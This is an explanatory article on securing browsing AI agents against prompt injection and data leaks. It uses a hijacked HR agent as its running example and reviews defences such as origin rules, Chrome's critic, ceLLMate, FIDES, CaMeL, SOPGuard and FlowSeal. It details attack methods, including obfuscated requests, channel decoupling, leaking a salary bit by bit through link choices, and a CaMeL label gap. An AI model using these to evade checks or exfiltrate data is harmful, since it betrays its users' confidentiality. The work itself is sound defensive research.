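Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored site data. Hidden text then can't make the agent fetch figures from the salary portal. If the text makes the agent log in to an attacker's account, the manager's own browser stays logged out of that account.

A logged-out browser protects only data the agent has not yet fetched, so the manager also needs a new conversation that shares no memory with the old one. When a task requires a login, Trail of Bits suggests that the user log in again inside the separate browser. Doing so is inconvenient and gives the agent access to that account again.

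A company can also replace general tools with narrow ones, such as one that works only with Gmail. Trail of Bits warn that this could take dozens of tools and leave the agent unable to work on unfamiliar sites. Vardanyan, whose company sells a browsing agent, would accept that limit and build specialised agents. His "LinkedIn Researcher" can use LinkedIn and public search but not email or files.

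Vardanyan's software also blocks clicks on anything labelled with words such as "delete", "transfer" or "password" unless the user confirms. The model can't override this check, but it covers only buttons whose labels contain a listed word. The supplier's button is probably labelled "Submit", which the check would miss.

A mail connector that the manager switched on months ago and never uses is as useful to an attacker as one she uses daily, so it makes sense to leave connectors off until a task needs them.

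### No origin, one origin or several

Trail of Bits also proposes an automatic rule based on origins. The browser keeps a list of the origins of every page the agent loads, and counts each file attached to the chat as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list determines which requests the agent may make.

| Origins in the context | Requests allowed | Example from the manager's day |
|---|---|---|
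| None | Any, including a web search | She has opened a new chat and typed a question |
| One | Only to that origin | The agent is comparing two years' bands in the salary portal |
| Several | None | She has also attached the deal memo |

The rule forbids all requests in the last case because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

After the salary comparison, the agent can't open the questionnaire, which has a different origin. If the manager attaches a copy of the form instead, the context contains material from two origins, so the agent can't submit anything. The attack fails even if the hidden text fully deceives the model. In a new chat, the agent can open the questionnaire and submit it with the headcount the manager types.

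But the agent is not allowed to look up the headcount in the HR system and enter it in the form, which is the sort of task people want an agent for. The rule would also forbid both examples of office work that *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) uses to promote Google's Chrome for companies. In one, a recruiter's agent reads public profiles and creates candidate files in the company's recruiting system. In the other, a finance team's agent logs in to several billing sites and reconciles the invoices.

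Even research becomes awkward. Trail of Bits counts a web search as several origins because the results come from many sites. On a strict reading, the agent could search but not open any of the results. A user who attached two PDF files couldn't ask for a search at all.

The rule also has gaps. It lists pages and attachments but not text the user pastes. If the manager pasted the salary table into an empty chat and then opened the questionnaire, the list would contain only the supplier's origin, and the agent could send the table there. Saved memories create the same problem unless the agent records their origins. Even with only one origin in the context, the agent may leak data within that site, as when Trail of Bits sent stolen Instagram messages out through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a proposal for further research and reports no tests of it.

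### How Chrome decides which sites are relevant

Google takes a less drastic approach in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a design that lets the agent combine sites if they are relevant to the task.

The model that plans the agent's actions proposes which sites to use. A separate gating function selects the relevant ones and sorts them into read-only and read-writable origins. The agent may read content from both, but may click and type only on read-writable origins. The browser can withhold everything else from the model, including unrelated frames within a page. Data from the permitted origins can then go only to the read-writable ones.

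The gating function never sees web content, so the hidden text can't reach it directly. When the planner tries to visit a new site, or a page redirects automatically, another model checks whether the destination is relevant. A fixed check also restricts any web address the model composes to known public addresses. That should stop an agent from adding a salary figure to the end of an address on the attacker's site.

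Chrome checks individual actions with the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that runs after the planner has chosen an action. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and checks only whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic vetoes the action, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

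The questionnaire is a hard case for both checks. The manager asked for a completed form, so typing in its remarks box appears to serve her goal. To reject the action, the critic would have to receive the text and identify it as pay data, and Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata include what the agent types. The gating function should exclude the salary portal from this task, but the planner may also use pages the user explicitly shared earlier in the session. If she shared the portal that morning, the agent could still send the bands to the supplier's writable site.

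Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how robust that decision is to malicious input. Hiding web content from the gating function partly addresses this concern, but the planner that proposes the sites still reads hostile pages. If the manager had asked for "whatever the supplier needs to give us a quote", a hijacked planner could propose the salary portal, and the gating function might approve it as relevant to that request.

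Google's first version was also simpler than the full design, because it tracked only the read-writable set. That may be why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins in the Washington tests a few weeks later. Berschadski wrote in August 2026 that Chrome limits agents to sites relevant to the immediate task, but didn't mention a separate read-only set. Google continually tests the system with automated attacks, but neither post gives a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much these checks add to the model's own resistance.

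### Policies supplied by websites

Agent Origin Sets permit or forbid clicking and typing on a whole site. ceLLMate, a Chrome extension from Meng and colleagues, can allow one action on a site and forbid another. It inspects HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server.

Meng and colleagues apply their rules to requests because rules about clicks are easy to get around. In an early trial, they stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, but it reached the site by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. A click at a given point on the screen could also mean almost anything, while a request to place an order has a recognisable form whichever button produced it.

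The system works in four steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches each type of request to an action such as viewing the shopping cart or placing an order.
2. The website, a company administrator or another trusted party writes policies that allow an action, deny it or set a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model reads the user's request and the policy descriptions, but no web content, and selects the narrowest set of policies that permits the task. The user confirms the selection.
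4. The extension blocks requests that the selected policies don't allow.

Conditions need careful wording. An agent limited to orders under $50 could still place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task. Some mistakes gave the agent the wrong permission. For example, when asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, one model selected the policy for adding items to a shopping cart.

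The ceLLMate researchers tested its blocking on the assumption that an attacker had already taken full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts for attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, including stealing access tokens and deleting projects. The user's task required permission only to read and write issues, which are GitLab's entries for bugs and requests. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. In a separate timing test, it slowed a series of page visits by 7% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap.

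The GitLab result is convincing for the attacks it covers, because no model had to recognise an attack. But all 12 attacks required actions that the policy forbade. If a policy allows the agent to comment on an issue, ceLLMate doesn't inspect the comment, so the agent could post a password there. The same weakness applies to the questionnaire, because the manager's task requires submitting a form, and the salary bands would go out in that permitted request. ceLLMate would still stop the hidden text from sending the agent to the salary portal, since the task doesn't involve that site.

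Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that ceLLMate depends on correct policies and burdens web developers. Meng and colleagues compare the work to the technical documentation developers already write, but they had to compile their own GitLab sitemap of 51 functions by hand. Any actions missing from a site's sitemap get no more protection than they have today. ceLLMate also doesn't inspect WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. An employer could more realistically write policies for a few internal systems than wait for every supplier to publish a sitemap, and it wouldn't want to trust a malicious supplier's sitemap anyway.

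### Restricted modes and administrator settings

OpenAI offers a cruder restriction, Lockdown Mode, that companies can use without anyone else's cooperation. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it limits outgoing network requests to block the last stage of data theft. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that it turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research, image retrieval and file downloads, among other features.

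In this mode, the manager's agent couldn't fill in the questionnaire. She could still upload the supplier's proposal and ask about it, but OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a cached web page could make the answer wrong.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* recommends Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. Administrators turn it on by creating dedicated roles, according to AI News' *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels change ChatGPT security*, so an employer could apply it to the acquisition team alone. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that administrators choose which connected apps, and which functions within them, stay available. Each app they keep could let data out again,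 since it may have network access.

Other vendors restrict particular sites or documents. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. Chrome's agent asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list. Such a general list would probably not include one company's salary portal. Microsoft's encrypted sensitivity labels can keep Copilot from summarising a document, with the exception for Edge described earlier.

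Google also extends a company's access controls to its employees' agents. Berschadski says an agent can't access or export data unless the employee is authorised to do so. For the manager, the export restriction matters more, because she is allowed to read both the portal and the memo. A rule that lets the agent do whatever she is allowed to do would not solve the confused-deputy problem.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid agentic browsers altogether until browsers have a better security design.

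### Why a site is the wrong unit for company data

Most of these safeguards permit or forbid whole websites, but the deal memo may be on the same site as documents that very different people can read. A site-level rule allows the agent to copy the memo into any of those documents, though it may block a harmless transfer to another site.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, demonstrated both errors on 28 test websites. They examined Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, which asks for approval when the agent sends data to a different origin. In one test, a malicious direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same network. In all 25 runs, SOPGuard did not ask for approval and the address became public.

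In another test, the user wanted to check a discount on a speaker, so the agent had to carry the product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine. SOPGuard triggered an approval request in all 25 runs, although the transfer contained nothing secret. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in the full test set, 22 required moving data between origins.

Zverev and colleagues assumed the worst case and replaced the model's actions with the attacker's as soon as the model read the message. The 25 successful leaks therefore don't measure how often a model would obey the message. Zverev and colleagues also propose a defence that competes with SOPGuard, but the result follows from SOPGuard's design. SOPGuard checks only transfers between origins, and this transfer stayed within a single origin.

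The same mismatch appears when the other safeguards are applied to the manager's work.

| Action | Trail of Bits' rule | Agent Origin Sets | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter headcount from the HR system in the supplier's form, as she asked | Blocks it | Allow it if both sites are relevant | Allows it if the policies permit both actions |
| Enter salary bands already in the context in the same form | Blocks it | Allow it unless the critic objects | Allows it if the policies permit submission |
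| Save a summary of the deal memo in a folder on the same host that all of HR can open | Allows it if the memo's host is the only origin | Allow it if the host is writable, unless the critic objects | Depends on whether the policies distinguish the folders |

A page's origin doesn't show who wrote its text, because outsiders can add text to a company's internal sites. The agent can therefore find both a malicious instruction and the confidential data it targets on the same internal site. Zverev and colleagues argue that only the site's operator can identify which parts of a page outsiders wrote and which parts are confidential.

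The company could reduce the mismatch by moving the acquisition files to a separate host, open only to the deal team and closed to outside contributors. An origin rule would then match the memo's access list much more closely. The agent could work freely within that site but would need permission to take anything out. However, the company would have to do this for each sensitive project, and the manager would lose the agent's help whenever planning for the competitor's staff required her own company's salary bands.

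## Tracking data labels from source to destination

Information-flow control attaches rules to data instead of websites, so it can treat the deal memo and the canteen menu differently even if both are on the same host. Each piece of data has a label, anything the agent makes from the data inherits that label, and software checks the label before the agent writes anywhere. Dorothy Denning gave the method a mathematical form in 1976, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents.

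### Who may read a mixture

Confidentiality labels record who may see the data, and integrity labels record how far the agent may trust it. SPA, the agent with labelled memories described earlier, uses the same two kinds of label.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a confidentiality label that is simply the set of people permitted to read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people permitted to read both may read the result. Suppose the manager's employer has granted these permissions:

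- **Salary portal:** HR manager, HR director, finance director
- **Deal memo:** HR manager, finance director, chief executive

A text that draws on both sources gets the intersection of the two sets, which is the HR manager and the finance director.

The software allows each write only if everyone who can read the destination is in the set of permitted readers. The supplier can read the questionnaire but isn't in that set, so the software refuses the write.

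This check doesn't depend on wording, so it blocks the salary bands whether the agent copies them, translates them or encodes them in Base64. It also blocks the vague sentence about hiring several hundred people in the spring, because the memo was in the agent's context when the agent wrote that sentence. The same check blocks saving a summary of the memo to a folder open to all of HR, even though no outsider would see the summary and an origin rule might allow it.

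However, a set of readers can't specify what the data may be used for. If the finance director wants the pay bands for his own salary negotiation, the check still allows it.

Integrity labels combine the other way round, so a text is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Costa and colleagues use the two kinds of label for two policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second is the comparison of readers, which limits where a hijacked agent can send data but doesn't, on its own, stop the hidden text from taking over the agent.

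Both policies can also block the manager's own request. She wants the agent to enter the headcount, which comes from an HR system whose data the supplier isn't allowed to see. Her employer could give the headcount a separate label that lets suppliers see it. But if the model reads a whole page of HR data, the software can't tell which parts influenced the model's next sentence. To be safe, it assumes that all of them did and gives the headcount the strictest label on the page.

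### FIDES and its hidden variables

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that avoids some of this mixing by hiding data from the model that plans its actions. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send her three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planning model calls the mail tool and receives a placeholder for the emails. It passes the placeholder to the messaging tool, and an ordinary program inserts the text just before the message is sent. An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read it.

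If the user wants a summary instead, the planner calls a second, quarantined model to write one. This model can read the emails but has no tools, and its output goes into another variable.

Sometimes the planner has to know something about the emails before it can choose the next step. For example, the user may ask the agent to create a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. FIDES handles this case as follows:

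1. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
2. The planner reads that answer and nothing else from the emails.
3. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and the guests into a variable.
4. The planner passes the variable to the calendar tool.

A yes-or-no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so FIDES adds the answer's type to the label. A policy may then accept a "yes" from an untrusted source even if it would reject a full sentence from that source.

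Malicious content can still deceive the quarantined model. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the model return an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary to the right person, so it offers limited protection against reframing. A stricter policy could require the text itself to come from trusted sources, but that would block most email summaries.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions.

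The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to guess or mark far more of its data as untrusted.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Kind of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
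|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four rows, the unprotected agent scores 84%, the basic agent with checks 42% and FIDES 50%. Hiding data recovered only a small part of the drop caused by the checks. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

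With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle variables better. But a better model can't complete the tasks that the policy blocks by design, such as the many banking tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

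### CaMeL writes the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task without reading any outside content. A quarantined model extracts values from that content when the program needs them. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the policies before sensitive tool calls. (SPA also plans before it reads.)

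Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeating each task three times. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also has a planning model write a program. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
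| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, with its checks | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |

Keeping outside content away from the planner stopped nearly every attack by itself. The policy checks stopped the rest but almost halved the number of completed tasks. As with SPA, so few attacks succeeded without the checks that it is hard to tell how much protection the checks add.

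Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planning model mark certain outside data as trusted in advance. When Garby and colleagues removed that option in tests with two other models, the number of completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one and from 31 to 26 with the other. Randori's small lead over CaMeL without checks means little because, with only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points either way.

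### SOPGuard's labels in a browser

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, applies labels in a browser. Its labels record only the origin of the data. It has five components, which would handle the manager's session like this:

1. **Labelling:** When the agent reads the salary bands, SOPGuard marks them with the portal's origin.
2. **Label database:** SOPGuard stores the marked data, so the label survives when the agent moves to another page.
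3. **Label propagation:** If the agent works out an average from the bands, the average gets the portal's label too.
4. **Detection:** When the agent is about to type into the questionnaire, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the supplier's origin.
5. **User confirmation:** The origins differ, so SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the manager. The agent may type the text only if she approves.

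SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00. The browser took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and its success on ordinary tasks did not change significantly across four sets of tests. SOPGuard therefore adds much less overhead than the checks in FIDES and CaMeL, but largely because the user must make the hardest decision.

Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user authorised it, so their violation rate of zero means that none of the targeted data reached another site without approval. If the manager approved sending the salary bands without looking at them, the supplier would receive them and the rate would still be zero.

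She may also find the question hard to answer well. The headcount she asked for and the salary bands she didn't ask for can both come from the same HR system, so a warning that named only the two sites would look the same for either, and she would have to see the text itself to tell them apart. Even "www.example.com" and "example.com" count as different origins, so a company with many internal hosts could get warnings about routine transfers, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

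In tests by Zverev and colleagues, SOPGuard showed a prompt about a harmless product name but missed a private address that stayed within one site. Reader sets could have distinguished the two cases if someone had supplied the right ones.

### FlowSeal and requests that look like ordinary work

An outsider can also get data from an agent without planting instructions for it to obey. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, study an agent that answers messages on someone's behalf. In their main example, Jane's agent knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to find it out. They devised three attacks:

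- **Collaborative Workspace Lure:** Emily shares a page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills it in with what it knows about Mark.
- **Semantic Obfuscation Attack:** Emily lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing, but the statements it leaves are true.
- **Channel Decoupling Attack:** Emily's email asks the agent to reply only with the word "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

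A supplier could use the second attack on the manager's agent by sharing a sheet with several guesses for each pay grade and asking the agent to remove the wrong ones.

Shim and colleagues first tried the attacks on an agent with a detailed defensive prompt, which tells it to seek consent whenever someone requests information. Earlier attacks had obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items from this agent. The new attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6%, because the agent often didn't recognise the task as a request for information and so didn't seek consent.

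The FlowSeal defence has two layers. One, the cooperative layer, consists of a prompt and four functions. The agent can use these functions to list protected records, find out whose data a draft contains, ask for consent, or have a draft checked, but a deceived agent might never call them.

The mandatory layer is a program between the agent and its tools. It tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows writes to trusted recipients and blocks writes to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, it passes the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". That model isn't given the conversation, so Emily can't persuade it directly.

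| Measure | Defensive prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Items leaked, Collaborative Workspace Lure | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Items leaked, Semantic Obfuscation Attack | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Items leaked, Channel Decoupling Attack | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal's success depends heavily on the separate language model, because the program guarantees that the check takes place but the model decides the result. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that blocked every write to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no ordinary tasks. When they let all such writes through, the first attack obtained 24.9% of the items. Their proof of confidentiality also makes an exception for this model's mistakes.

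FlowSeal also withholds too much. In another test, the person whose data were requested always consented when asked. Under FlowSeal, the agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the Semantic Obfuscation Attack obtained 34.7% of the items against PrivacyChecker, an existing defence, and none against FlowSeal. That test counted only verbatim disclosures, so it could have missed paraphrases. In the simulated tests, FlowSeal added about $0.017 to the cost of each run and made the agent 37% slower than with no defence.

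None of these results covers the hidden text in the questionnaire, because Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study. They write that an injection could make the agent disclose data without invoking the defence. This seems inconsistent with an interceptor that handles every outgoing call, and testing the claim would have been useful.

### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

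In the agent loop that Costa and colleagues give for FIDES, the language model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code then tests the call against the policy and blocks it if the test fails. The model can't skip this test, even when malicious content has manipulated it. This contradicts Shim and colleagues, who write that the model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would make FIDES vulnerable to their attacks.

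Shim and colleagues are right that the two systems address different threats. FIDES assumes that the user's messages are trustworthy and that attackers work through the data its tools return. But Emily's emails and shared pages would normally reach the agent as tool results too. If Mark's diagnosis had a correct reader label, FIDES should block the agent from writing it on a page Emily can read.

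The deletion attack is harder to judge. If the agent has read Mark's records directly, FIDES gives their label to every tool call the agent then proposes, including a deletion. FIDES may or may not refuse the deletion, depending on whether the policy treats deleting a line as sending information. Shim and colleagues didn't run their attacks against FIDES, partly because they couldn't connect it to their benchmark, so they have no measurements to support the claim.

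### Labels that grow until nothing may be sent

Each new source the agent reads can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. After reading the portal and the memo, the manager's agent can write only to her and the finance director. If it then reads her confidential correspondence with an employee, the intersection contains only the manager. For the rest of the session, the agent can't send anything to anyone else, even a request to book a meeting room.

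This is why the basic agent in the FIDES tests failed so many tasks. Hidden variables help when the planner doesn't need to see the data, and labels on individual fields help when the source provides them. Starting a new session also helps because it clears the context.

Costa and colleagues describe another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the messages that influenced an answer, then has the model regenerate the answer from those messages alone. If the memo didn't influence the request for a meeting room, the new version doesn't need the memo's label. FIDES could use this method, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their tests to keep the design simple.

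Labels can also spread when the agent makes a mistake. If a program fails, the planning model usually needs the error message to repair it, but that message may contain text from outside, which would make the repaired program untrusted. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL censors its error messages and starts each new attempt with a clean label, with no formal guarantee that this is safe. Randori first tries out programs on simulated data, which contains nothing from outside, and runs only the finished program on the real accounts. This works for a bank account with 11 known tools but would be harder with a supplier's form that the agent has never seen.

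### Who may declassify

Since labels only become stricter, somebody has to be able to relax them, or the supplier will never receive even the headcount.

SOPGuard and FlowSeal give this power to different people. SOPGuard asks the user, who may not be entitled to decide. The manager may read the deal memo, but because it is restricted to the acquisition team, she can't release it to a supplier on her own authority. FlowSeal asks the person the data are about. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but it would mean asking every employee about a table of pay by grade, and a planned acquisition has no such person. A company would probably want the owner of each of its systems to decide, but neither design provides for that.

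Declassification changes the label that controls who can read the data, while endorsement changes the label that controls how much the agent trusts it. Garby and colleagues prove that, in their system, endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. If the agent wrongly endorses the supplier's instructions, it may carry out the wrong task, but the list of who can read the salary bands doesn't change, so they still can't go to the supplier. Each endorsement is also an explicit command in the program, so a reviewer can find it.

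In Randori, the planning model writes these endorsements before it reads any outside content, so an attacker can't manipulate it into adding one. The model can still misjudge what will be safe.

A company can avoid some case-by-case decisions by deciding in advance when data may be released. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose Data Flow Control, which enforces such conditions inside the database. An administrator writes a policy on how results may draw on a table, such as one that bars members of the public from receiving any figure based on fewer than three people. When the agent sends a query, the database counts the people behind each figure and drops the figures that fail. The agent can't avoid the rule by rewording its query.

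Summers and colleagues tested an early version with one policy on part of a standard set of database queries. It added almost no time to most of them and had at least ten times less overhead than methods that record the full derivation of each result. They don't yet know how well it would work with thousands of policies.

The policy also checks each query separately. The two payroll averages described earlier, one for five people and one for the same group except its head, both meet the minimum of three people, but together they reveal her salary. Summers and colleagues list sequences of queries as an open problem. The database can't track an average once it enters the agent's context, so they would like other tools to support the same kind of policy.

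### Leaks through choices

An agent can reveal a secret without writing any of it. Suppose the supplier's site has two harmless pages, A and B, and the hidden text makes the agent choose between them according to the head of department's salary. The agent writes the salary in thousands as a binary number of eight digits, then opens A for each 0 and B for each 1. For a salary of 120,000:

120 = 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 = 01111000 in binary

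The supplier's server records visits to A, B, B, B, B, A, A and A, which the supplier can decode as 120. Each choice between two pages reveals one bit, so eight choices can distinguish 2⁸ = 256 values. Ten choices would be enough to identify the competitor from a list of 1,000 companies. None of the addresses contains salary data, so a filter on outgoing text would find nothing.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes along directly but not what an observer can infer from the order of its actions. They considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially prevent the agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

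Yes-or-no answers from the quarantined model could make such leaks easier. Each answer discloses at most one bit, but a policy that checks each answer separately would also allow eight of them. A company that allowed such answers would need to track the total number of bits disclosed about each secret.

CaMeL tries to track choices as well, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. In the first, a program sets two variables, "rich" and "temp", to true and then takes these steps:

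1. If the account balance is above a threshold, it sets "temp" to false.
2. If "temp" is still true, it sets "rich" to false.
3. If "rich" is still true, it sends an email to the attacker.

The email goes out exactly when the balance is above the threshold. CaMeL should treat "rich" as secret, since its value depends on the balance. But CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value, and when the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2. "Rich" is therefore still labeled public in step 3, and CaMeL allows the email.

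The second gap is that the code that restarts CaMeL after a failure doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret and so reveal one bit of it. An attacker's program could therefore reveal the whole secret by failing or succeeding repeatedly.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the current conversation with the model. When a program makes a choice that depends on a secret, everything it does as a result becomes secret too. In the example with the two pages, the request for page A or B would have the salary's label, and a tool that checked this label would refuse to send the request.

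Every program in the language, including those the model writes while the agent is running, provably satisfies a property called noninterference. For example, two runs might differ only in the head's salary, which is 120,000 in one and 90,000 in the other. If both programs always finish, each result visible to an outsider who may not see salaries has the same probability in both runs, so the outsider learns nothing about her pay from the results.

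The guarantee is weaker for programs that may stop early, because whether they stop can depend on the secret. Each result that the outsider could observe may then be more likely in one run than in the other. Garby and colleagues prove that these differences in probability add up to at most *d*₁ + *d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that the two runs fail to finish. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, for example, the total can't exceed six percentage points.

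A computer has checked the proofs, and they cover the program that runs the agent as well as its design. They don't cover a browser, since Garby and colleagues tested their agent only on simulated banking tasks. They also depend on the labels being right. If the salary portal marked its data as public, the agent could send that data to the supplier without violating the theorem. If the manager restarted the task each time it stopped, each attempt could reveal a little more, as in CaMeL's restart loop.

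## Filters, human approval and logs at the point of release

Agents that keep a label on every piece of data are still mostly research prototypes. Many companies already run data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data as it is used or sent out and blocks what policy forbids. Microsoft and Google now apply their DLP tools to browsing agents too. The manager's employer could combine DLP with approval requests and logs without waiting for a new kind of agent.

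### How DLP recognises confidential data

Like Google's DLP rules for Gemini, Microsoft's software matches keywords and character patterns, then runs further checks to reduce false alarms. One check is a validation function, which for a payment card number is typically a checksum. This is a calculation on the digits that every real card number passes, but only about one in ten random numbers does. Another check looks for supporting evidence near the match, such as an expiry date.

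A salary has no checksum, and "120,000" could be pay, a price or a number of units, so the software must rely on nearby words such as "salary" or "grade". An agent that copied the whole pay table into the supplier's remarks box would probably include such words, so a pattern rule would have a fair chance of catching it.

Fingerprinting compares outgoing text with particular documents. In one common version, the software calculates a short code from every run of, say, eight consecutive words in the deal memo and stores the codes. It then blocks any outgoing text that produces enough of the same codes. The company doesn't have to list its secrets in advance, but the competitor's name alone is too short to match, and a paraphrase changes most of the codes.

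Classifiers are machine-learning models trained on examples of a type of document, such as contracts or personnel files. They can recognise a document that contains no listed word, but a single sentence in a remarks box gives them little text to classify. DLP rules can also act on a file's sensitivity label, but the label doesn't carry over when the agent retypes the text.

### Where the inspection happens

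Microsoft offers data loss prevention (DLP) on the network, in the browser, in cloud services and email, and on employees' computers. DLP in each of these places leaves different gaps in its coverage of an agent's activity.

| Position | What the software can inspect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | Files, printing and the clipboard | Text the agent types without using the clipboard |
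| Browser | Text and files before the browser encrypts them | Sites outside the policy, and work in another browser |
| Company network | Outgoing traffic, if the company decrypts it | An agent running on its vendor's servers |
| AI service | Prompts, and files before the model uses them | What the agent later does with data it has read |

All four can miss an agent that reveals a salary through its choice of links.

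### What Microsoft and Google check

Microsoft opened agentic browsing in Edge for Business to a limited group of customers in May 2026. Its *New in Edge for Business* (2026) says that data protection rules, such as those on copying and pasting sensitive data, stay in force while Copilot browses. Microsoft's earlier *Protect your enterprise from shadow AI and more* (2026) said that a company's existing browser DLP policies would apply to the agent automatically.

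Microsoft's documentation describes those policies as covering two groups of destinations, not every website. The first is apps that employees open through the company's own Microsoft login, where the rules can restrict copying, pasting, printing and file transfers. The second is a list of 21 entries, nearly all AI services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, where the rules can block text and file uploads. The supplier's questionnaire is in neither group, so the employer would need DLP elsewhere to inspect the remarks box. Microsoft also warns that some of the listed services intermittently send content in encoded form to changing addresses, which can interfere with enforcement.

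If the salary portal uses the company login, a rule against copying from it might stop the theft. But an agent can read the data and type it elsewhere without using the clipboard, so the rule's success depends on whether Edge treats those actions as copying and pasting. An administrator could test this by having the agent enter data from a dummy pay table into a test form.

According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, Edge also limits the agent to sites the administrator has allowed, and a block list overrides the allowlist. The agent therefore couldn't reach the supplier's site until an administrator approved it.

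Berschadski writes that Google's Chrome Enterprise Premium inspects an agent's data transfers under the same kind of rules as an employee's. He gives the example of blocking transfers of financial or personal data to public language models. Google also lists limits on copying and pasting, masking of sensitive text typed into AI tools, and screen watermarks, which may deter an employee from photographing a page but won't deter an agent.

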